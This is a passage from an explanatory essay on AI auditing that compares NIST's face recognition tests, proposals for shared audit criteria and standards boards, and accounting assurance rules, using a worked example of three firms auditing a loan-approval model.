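Good results in NIST's test don't guarantee good results at a particular border or police station, partly because image quality varies. In the 2019 study, false negatives in mugshots were highest for Asian and American Indian people, but in lower-quality border photos they were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. According to NIST, for example, bad lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera that isn't adjusted for height can photograph tall or short people at an awkward angle.

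Auditors cannot rely on image quality scores alone to predict these errors. Singal (2026) reports in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* that, in tests by NIST and others, the software sometimes matched photos with poor scores.

The test also excludes human decisions. When police search for a suspect, for example, the operator may set the threshold to zero and ask for the 50 most similar faces. The search then returns 50 candidates even if the suspect is not in the gallery, so the false positive rate is 100% for every group. The outcome depends on whether the officer who reviews the list picks an innocent person. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people vary widely at this task and that their own sex and race can affect their judgement.

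The software may differ too, since developers can submit prototypes that they don't sell. For these reasons, Grother and colleagues advise system owners to use their own images to test the algorithm they run. A common test can help a buyer choose a product, but an auditor still has to examine the product in use.

Some objections to face recognition have nothing to do with error rates, so even a good accuracy test cannot resolve them. Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI advertised 100% accuracy for all demographic groups while facing legal action over how it had collected people's photos.

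### The case for shared criteria soon

Supporters of common criteria want buyers to be able to compare audits, and they want to prevent companies from shopping around for a favorable one. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, argue that governments should require AI audits by professional auditors who follow established standards under public oversight. They list the lack of universally accepted standards among the weaknesses of current audits.

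Research on other industries gives this view some support. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that more rule-based standards for financial audits in Belgium reduced errors and made auditors more independent. They also cite research in which companies shopped around for favourable auditors when there were no standards. An auditor with a clear rule can tell a client that a bad result follows from the rule and not from the auditor's opinion.

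But shared criteria do not guarantee agreement. In one study that Raji and colleagues describe, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made their inspections more accurate and consistent. The auditors of hiring tools in New York also calculated their prescribed metric, the impact ratio, in different ways.

Criteria don't stop companies from shopping for auditors either. Car emissions tests measure defined pollutants against fixed limits. Yet research cited by Raji and colleagues found that private garages with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. Car owners were also less likely to return to a garage that had failed their car. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a central fund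 rather than by the companies they audited.

NIST avoids this problem because it doesn't compete with other testers for business, and developers can't take the same test at a more lenient laboratory. An AI standard that fixed the metric and pass level, but let each vendor choose and pay its auditor, would have only part of what makes the face recognition test credible. A common test would still make a lenient auditor easier to catch, because a second auditor could repeat the test.

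### The proposal for a standing standards board

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that writing one fixed standard after another is harmful, because the standards multiply, contradict each other and go out of date. They point out that OpenAI changed the models behind ChatGPT and added image features within a year. Programs such as AutoGPT then let language models carry out multi-step plans, which earlier audits had not tested. A standard written for the original chatbot would not have covered these uses.

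Manheim and colleagues also worry that vendors will treat a limit as a target. If a regulator allowed a gap of five percentage points between women and men, a vendor that could cheaply reach two points might stop at just under five. Once a test becomes public, its contents can also leak into training data.

Their alternative is a permanent board that updates audit methods and issues guidance on new cases, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American accounting. Industry, regulators, auditors and affected people would take part. The board would rely mainly on broad principles, such as openness about how a company trained its model, with some minimum rules. It would also extend audits to a company's development process and safety culture. Auditors would report failures even if the company had since fixed them, because otherwise outsiders would not learn that it had built an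 unsafe system.

The history of NIST's test supports the case for a permanent institution. NIST added demographic results in 2019 and an entry requirement in 2026, while developers continued to submit new algorithms. But this history also counts against the claim that fixed criteria soon become useless, because the test still asks whether two photos show the same person, and comparing results from 2010 and 2018 still shows progress. Rapid change is a bigger problem for general-purpose models, which gain new uses, than for a tool that only ranks CVs.

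Evidence conflicts on whether audits work better under principles or rules. Manheim and colleagues cite research that principles lead to better auditing, while the Belgian study supports rules. Raji and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Rules can make auditors more consistent, but very detailed rules can encourage them to follow a checklist and neglect unusual cases. A board could therefore set exact rules for calculating a selection rate and leave more to auditors' judgement in the search for harms that nobody has measured before.

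Manheim and colleagues accept that a board wouldn't by itself prevent companies from capturing the process, and they support the proposal with comparisons to other industries, not with a trial. Testing that relies on one institution can also be interrupted. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported that NIST's face tests stopped for an upgrade in August 2025.

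### Separate tests for each sector

Other people want common tests within each sector instead of one for all AI. Raji and colleagues recommend precise questions tied to existing law. For example, an auditor could ask whether an advertising platform breaks a particular part of American housing law, instead of whether it is biased. Raji and colleagues also cite a study of companies' climate reports, in which some firms published detailed emissions figures and others only stock phrases. The study recommended separate metrics for each industry.

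Manheim and colleagues agree that uses differ and propose that their board have working groups for particular applications. AI that designs dental implants, for example, should meet a higher standard than AI that designs objects for an online game.

Face recognition is good evidence for using separate tests. Even within this one task, NIST reports separate results for mugshots, visa photos and border photos, and an algorithm that leads in one category may not lead in another. A single test for "AI accuracy" would hide much larger differences between tasks.

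The drawback of sector tests is that a general-purpose model could need many of them. It may screen CVs, summarise medical notes and answer legal questions, and Manheim and colleagues suggest that it may have to meet the requirements of every field in which people use it. Sector tests would also leave gaps wherever no regulator has written one. They suit hiring tools better than general-purpose models, but even a hiring test would need versions for different kinds of job.

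### The objection to state rules

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's two laws on AI auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the group said the laws would create a California-specific regime for audits and standards while national and international standards were still developing, which could make regulation more fragmented. OpenAI supported both laws but also asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

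BSA's members would benefit from fewer rules, but the objection is reasonable. If ten states each required a different bias test, a vendor would pay for ten audits, and buyers might still be unable to compare the results with a rival's. Manheim and colleagues describe a similar problem in pharmaceuticals, where inconsistent national standards duplicate work and do the most harm in poorer countries. The objection is weaker against the California laws as enacted, because they do not prescribe their own test.

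Waiting for international standards can also delay useful tests. NIST's 2019 demographic study was useful even though ISO was still writing the technical report from which NIST took the term "demographic differential". A national test can also attract developers from many countries. NIST's related test of faces in video, described in *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, is free and open to developers worldwide. One trusted national test may therefore reduce fragmentation before international standards are finished, though fifty competing state tests probably would not.

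Early audits can also help committees write better standards. Raji and colleagues note that the engineering association IEEE drew directly on Gender Shades in a project to write a standard for facial analysis. If regulators had forbidden outside audits until a standard existed, the committee would have had less to work with.

### The fear of rewarding the test

Critics of early benchmarks fear that companies will learn to pass the test without improving their systems. Evidence from other industries gives this fear some support. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients rated the wards as cleaner during inspection periods, and a study of restaurant grading that found inflated and inconsistent grades. The grading scheme also drew inspectors away from more serious hazards.

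Face recognition developers compete for high rankings and advertise them, but the improvement since 2010 looks real. The test photographs were secret, so developers could not game the test by memorising them, and NIST attributed much of the progress to a new kind of neural network. Secrecy does not stop developers from concentrating on whatever the test measures, however, and before 2019 the test gave them no reason to reduce demographic disparities.

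This is a reason to choose the measures carefully and add new ones, more than a reason to have no test. The danger is greater when the test has a pass mark, because vendors have little reason to improve once they pass. Publishing the full results, as NIST does, keeps some pressure on vendors that have already passed.

### Evidence that would decide between them

Researchers could test whether shared criteria stop vendors from shopping for lenient auditors. All auditors would use the same criteria, but half of the vendors would choose and pay their own auditors, while a central fund would assign auditors to the rest. If the vendors that chose their auditors still got more lenient reports, shared criteria would not be enough to prevent shopping.

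An agency could test Manheim and colleagues' claim that standards go stale by keeping one version of a test unchanged for several years while updating another. They would be right if the unchanged version became much worse at predicting errors in real use. If both versions predicted errors equally well, a fixed standard would be cheaper and make results easier to compare over time.

An agency could check for gaming by giving vendors a published test and a new secret one of the same difficulty. If scores rose only on the published test, the critics' fear would be justified. The case for sector tests depends on whether a specialised score predicts errors in hiring or medicine much better than a general one. BSA's objection depends on how often state rules force vendors to repeat the same work and how often the results conflict.

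Most of these studies would need reliable records of how AI systems fail in use. Raji and colleagues suggest a national system for reporting incidents, like those for drugs and aviation. They warn that complaints give a biased picture, since residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets. Complaints about hiring tools would be even harder to collect, because many rejected applicants do not know that software screened them. Researchers would also have to look for errors that nobody had reported.

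## What an audit report can claim without agreed benchmarks

Companies are already paying for AI audits, and most can't wait for a standards committee to agree on benchmarks. An auditor can still write a sound report by claiming only what the evidence and criteria support. Accountants have rules for this because they also examine subjects that accounting rules don't cover, such as greenhouse gas emissions.

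### When criteria are suitable

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for accountants around the world. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which most DSA auditors followed, defines criteria as "the benchmarks used to measure or evaluate the underlying subject matter". Before accepting a job, an auditor has to check that the criteria are suitable, which means that they pass five tests. For a model that approves or rejects loan applications, a criterion could fail them like this:

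| Test | What it requires | A criterion that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps readers make their decision | Speed, if readers want to know who gets a loan |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing that would probably change their decision | Overall accuracy, if one group's error rate is far higher |
| Reliability | Different auditors get reasonably consistent results | "Performs well" |
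| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | Accuracy on test data from which the vendor removed the hard cases |
| Understandability | Readers can understand the result | An unexplained score that combines 17 measures |

Whether a criterion is suitable depends on the auditor's conclusion. An impact ratio can pass all five tests if the conclusion is only about the ratio, but it is incomplete as a criterion for concluding that the model is fair, because it leaves out error rates that could change a reader's mind.

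Criteria that come from a law, or from a recognised body that follows an open process, normally count as suitable. But the IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations. The EU AI Act's "appropriate level" of accuracy comes from a law, yet an auditor would need something more precise before giving an opinion on it. Auditors may also use criteria that a company wrote for itself, but they must check that the criteria won't mislead readers, make sure readers can see them, and warn that the result may not suit other purposes.

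Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who finds no suitable criteria must decline the job unless a law requires it. If a law does require it, the report may not cite the standard. The standard also allows the auditor to examine only the aspect that has suitable criteria. The auditor should then consider whether that aspect is what readers need to know about, or whether the company has left out something less favorable.

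None of the four properties has suitable criteria for a general conclusion today, but each includes narrower questions that an auditor could answer:

| Property | Criteria for the whole property | A question an auditor could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | None that apply across uses | Did the model reach the vendor's declared accuracy on a stated dataset? |
| Fairness | None, because the definitions conflict | Was the impact ratio for two stated groups at least 0.80? |
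| Robustness | None; image classifiers have a common test but no pass level | Did decisions stay the same after a list of harmless changes to the applications? |
| Security | None for resisting attacks; SOC 2 has criteria for controls | Did the company's controls on access to the model work all year? |

Security comes closest to having an agreed benchmark, because accountants already examine security controls against the SOC 2 criteria. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has proposed an update to the criteria and is taking comments until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy. But even if a company controls access to its model perfectly, an applicant could still fool the model with a forged payslip.

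### Reasonable and limited assurance

Reasonable assurance is one of two levels of assurance in ISAE 3000. The auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an "acceptably low level" and states the conclusion positively, for example that the impact ratio was at least 0.80. The auditor of the loan model might recalculate the ratio from the original applications and test the bank's controls over those records.

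For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and does less work, such as questioning staff, looking for odd trends and checking a smaller sample. The auditor then words the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the ratio was below 0.80. They must also warn in the report that this assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

The IAASB leaves the acceptable risk to professional judgement and doesn't express it as a percentage. A single report can give reasonable assurance on one aspect and limited assurance on another. The level of assurance, like the four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describes how sure the auditor is rather than the quality of the system.

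### Findings without an opinion

An auditor can also report results without giving an opinion. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the auditor performs checks agreed with the client and reports the findings. Under the IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), readers judge the procedures and draw their own conclusions.

An agreed-upon procedures engagement suits AI well at present because the practitioner doesn't need a pass level. The procedures must be specific enough that another practitioner who repeated them would get equivalent results. "Recalculate the approval rate for each group from the January records" meets this requirement, but "test the model for bias" does not. The IAASB also warns against phrases such as "we certify", which imply an opinion, and words such as "significant", which people interpret differently.

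Because the client helps choose the procedures, a vendor could ask for ten checks that it knows the model will pass. A practitioner who realises that the procedures were chosen to bias readers must not accept the job, but an accountant with little experience of machine learning might not notice. The report must state that the practitioner makes no representation about whether the procedures were appropriate, and that further procedures might have revealed other matters. The accountants' international ethics code doesn't require independence for this kind of work, so the report must also state whether any independence rules applied.

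### Four claims and the evidence for them

The claims an auditor might make about an AI system run roughly from the easiest to support to the hardest:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Does it need an outside yardstick? |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran this test and got this result" | The test, data, system version and results | No |
| "The system met this criterion on this date" | The same, plus a pass level fixed beforehand and a margin of error | Only to show that the pass level is high enough |
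| "The company followed its own procedures" | Records, interviews and repeated checks over a period | No |
| "The system is fair" or "is secure" | Evidence on every kind of unfairness or attack that matters to readers | Yes, and none exists |

A claim about procedures may cover months of work by many people, so it needs more evidence than a claim about a single test. But a buyer learns less about the model's performance from a procedural claim, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. NTIA accepts that an audit may do no more than check whether a system's processes, controls and performance match the company's claims.

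No auditor can support the last claim, because an untried attack might work and definitions of fairness conflict.

Public descriptions of certificates can blur these claims. In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced that its AI platform aIQ Capture had earned AIUC-1 certification after more than 900 technical tests, and called this independent validation of "security, reliability and governance controls". In CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026), a co-founder of the audit software company Fieldguide linked the same certification to how AI agents behave against attacks designed to break them. A claim about controls differs from one about behaviour under attack, and a buyer would need the certificate's criteria to know which one it supports. The number of tests doesn't settle the matter, because 900 easy tests could be less demanding than a smaller number of hard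 ones.

### One loan model and three audits

Suppose a vendor sells its loan-approval model to banks. In January 2026, one bank used version 3.2 on 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. It approved 760 from group A and 620 from group B, so the impact ratio for group B was 0.82. Six months later, 720 of the approved applicants in group A and 540 in group B were up to date with their payments.

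The vendor hires three competent firms, Ash, Birch and Cedar. They use different yardsticks, and each can truthfully sign a sentence that sounds reassuring:

| Firm | Yardstick | Type of work | Sentence it could sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | The vendor's policy for releasing new versions | Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the vendor followed its release policy, in all material respects, when it released version 3.2." |
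| Birch | An impact ratio of at least 0.80 | Limited assurance | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that version 3.2 had an impact ratio below 0.80 in January 2026." |
| Cedar | None | Agreed-upon procedures | "We compared approvals with payment records. After six months, 94.7% of approved applicants in group A and 87.1% in group B were up to date." |

The vendor could now advertise its model as "independently examined by three firms", and a bank that wants to buy it might wrongly think that all three had reached the same favourable verdict. Ash's opinion would be just as favourable if the release policy didn't mention fairness. Birch did too little work to state positively that the ratio was above 0.80. Cedar didn't endorse anything, and its figures show that approved applicants in group B were more than twice as likely to fall behind. None of the three tried to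 trick the model.

A regulator could make the same mistake with a form that only records whether a third party has audited the system. If the regulator instead required the two groups' repayment rates to be within five percentage points of each other, the model would fail because the gap is 7.6 points, even though all three signed sentences would still be true.

The word "assurance" also has more than one meaning. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses it for voluntary reviews meant to improve a system throughout its development. The IAASB uses it for work that ends in a conclusion about whether something met its criteria, and treats consulting as a separate service. A buyer should therefore check whether an "assurance report" contains such a conclusion.

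### Lenient criteria and lenient auditors

Since Ash, Birch and Cedar would all produce usable publicity, the vendor has little reason to pay for a harder audit. Lam and colleagues warn that little stops AI auditors from making their audits as easy as possible to pass to win clients. An auditor who adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires may lose business to one who doesn't. Companies can also influence what auditors ask. Raji and colleagues criticise the "cooperative audit" of pymetrics, a hiring-tool company, because pymetrics helped frame the auditors' questions.

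An agreed pass level would remove only some of this freedom. Pollution limits were already fixed in the Indian state of Gujarat, the site of the trial of environmental auditors that Raji and colleagues cite. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the trial, which covered 473 industrial plants. Under the usual system, plants chose their auditors and often paid them too little to cover the cost of measuring pollution. Independent repeat measurements showed that 29% of these audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit.

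For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Inspectors secretly repeated a sample of each auditor's measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants they audited then polluted less. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. The result may not carry over to AI, since a smoke measurement is easier to repeat than a fairness audit.

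Spot checks on AI audits would be practical where the first auditor used a fixed test. A regulator could pay another firm to recalculate Birch's impact ratio from the bank's records, which would probably take a few days. Ash's opinion would take longer to check because it is based on interviews and judgement.

### Liability for a wrong conclusion

Auditors don't know how much they would owe if a system they approved caused harm. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose AI causes an accident after an auditor, working with due care, gave an unqualified opinion that it was safe. If the auditor had to pay for every such accident, few people would take the job. The paper suggests considering legal exemptions or insurance to protect auditors.

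Insurance is better for the public than a broad exemption, because an injured passenger could still get compensation and insurers could charge careless auditors more. The exemption would remove one of the few penalties for approving a system without examining it properly. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". That danger would grow if neither the company nor its auditor were held responsible for a misleading report.

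Narrow claims also reduce the risk for auditors. If a court later found the loan model discriminatory by another measure, Birch's sentence about the impact ratio would still be true, but the claim that "the model is fair" would be much harder to defend.

Many accountants will need to hire machine-learning experts for this work. Under ISAE 3000, they must evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, and they remain fully responsible for the conclusion. The IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on using outside experts in assurance and agreed-upon procedures engagements, effective 15 December 2026.

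### Exclusions, uncertainty and expiry dates

ISAE 3000 requires a report to identify its criteria, summarise the work and describe any significant limitations of the measurement. NTIA considers it especially important to disclose an audit's scope and method when benchmarks vary. AI auditors should also list what they left out, which in Birch's case would be accuracy, robustness, security and every other measure of fairness.

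Financial auditors also have standard ways to report a problem, which AI auditors could borrow. A qualified opinion means that everything is in order "except for" a stated matter. An adverse opinion means that the problem is serious and widespread, and a disclaimer means that the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to form an opinion. Lam and colleagues note that AI auditing has no widely adopted equivalent, so even a "pass" is hard to interpret.

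Stating the uncertainty can change how readers see a result. The loan model's impact ratio was 0.82 across 2,000 applications. If these resemble a random sample of future applications, the long-run ratio could plausibly be between 0.77 and 0.87. Birch can therefore conclude that the model met the criterion in January, but not that it will continue to meet it.

Updates are a larger problem. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor has no duty to do more work on the subject after the report's date. If the vendor releases version 3.3 a month later, all three firms' sentences remain true of version 3.2, but buyers may still see them on the vendor's website. The bank could also change the model's behaviour without an update by raising the score an applicant needs.

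A report should therefore state the version and settings it covers, and expire on a fixed date or after a material change, whichever comes first. The auditor and the vendor would have to agree beforehand on what counts as material. New training data or a new approval threshold probably should count, but a cosmetic change to the application form, such as a new font, shouldn't.

AIUC-1 requires tests of an agent's behaviour at least once a quarter, according to CPA Practice Advisor. That is much better than a single test, but a vendor that updated its agent the day after a test could run the new version for almost three months before it was tested. Repeating a full audit after every update would be too expensive for many companies. It would be cheaper to rerun a fixed set of tests automatically on each new version and call the auditor back if a result got worse.

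### How much the auditor can see

The evidence behind a claim also depends on the auditor's access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds:

| Access | What the auditor can do with the loan model |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit applications and read the decisions |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as probabilities |
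| White-box | Inspect and retrain the whole model |
| Outside-the-box | Read the training data, documents and internal test results |

With only black-box access, an auditor can't test a model separately from the filters around it, which makes faults hard to trace. Farley and Lansang imagine an audit of an insurer's pricing model in which test applications reveal higher prices in some parts of town. The auditor finds the cause only by examining the insurer's development practices, which show that the model relied on old data from a time when more young drivers lived in those areas.

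Cen and Alur argue that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it works for any type of model, puts fewer secrets at risk, and shows how the system would behave in practice. These are good reasons to require black-box access everywhere, but it supports claims about approval rates much better than claims about security.

Companies worry that giving auditors deeper access will expose their models to theft. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any analysis they like through an interface that stops them from copying the model. Auditors could also work in a secure room or under legal duties of confidentiality.

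Access to frontier models has improved since then, though not consistently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that some outside evaluators have received more time and read models' written reasoning. But evaluators still often get days rather than weeks, and can't always verify what developers tell them. The paper proposes three standard levels of access, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. If developers adopted these levels, an audit report could state how much access the evaluators had in a few words.

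With all of these remedies, Birch's conclusion would be longer but much harder to misread:

> Based on limited work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that version 3.2, with the settings one bank used in January 2026, had an impact ratio below 0.80 for group B. The ratio for future applicants could plausibly be as low as 0.77. We saw the bank's decisions and records, but not the model or its training data. We did not examine accuracy, robustness, security or any other measure of fairness. This report expires on 31 July 2027, or earlier if the vendor or the bank makes a material change to the model or its settings.
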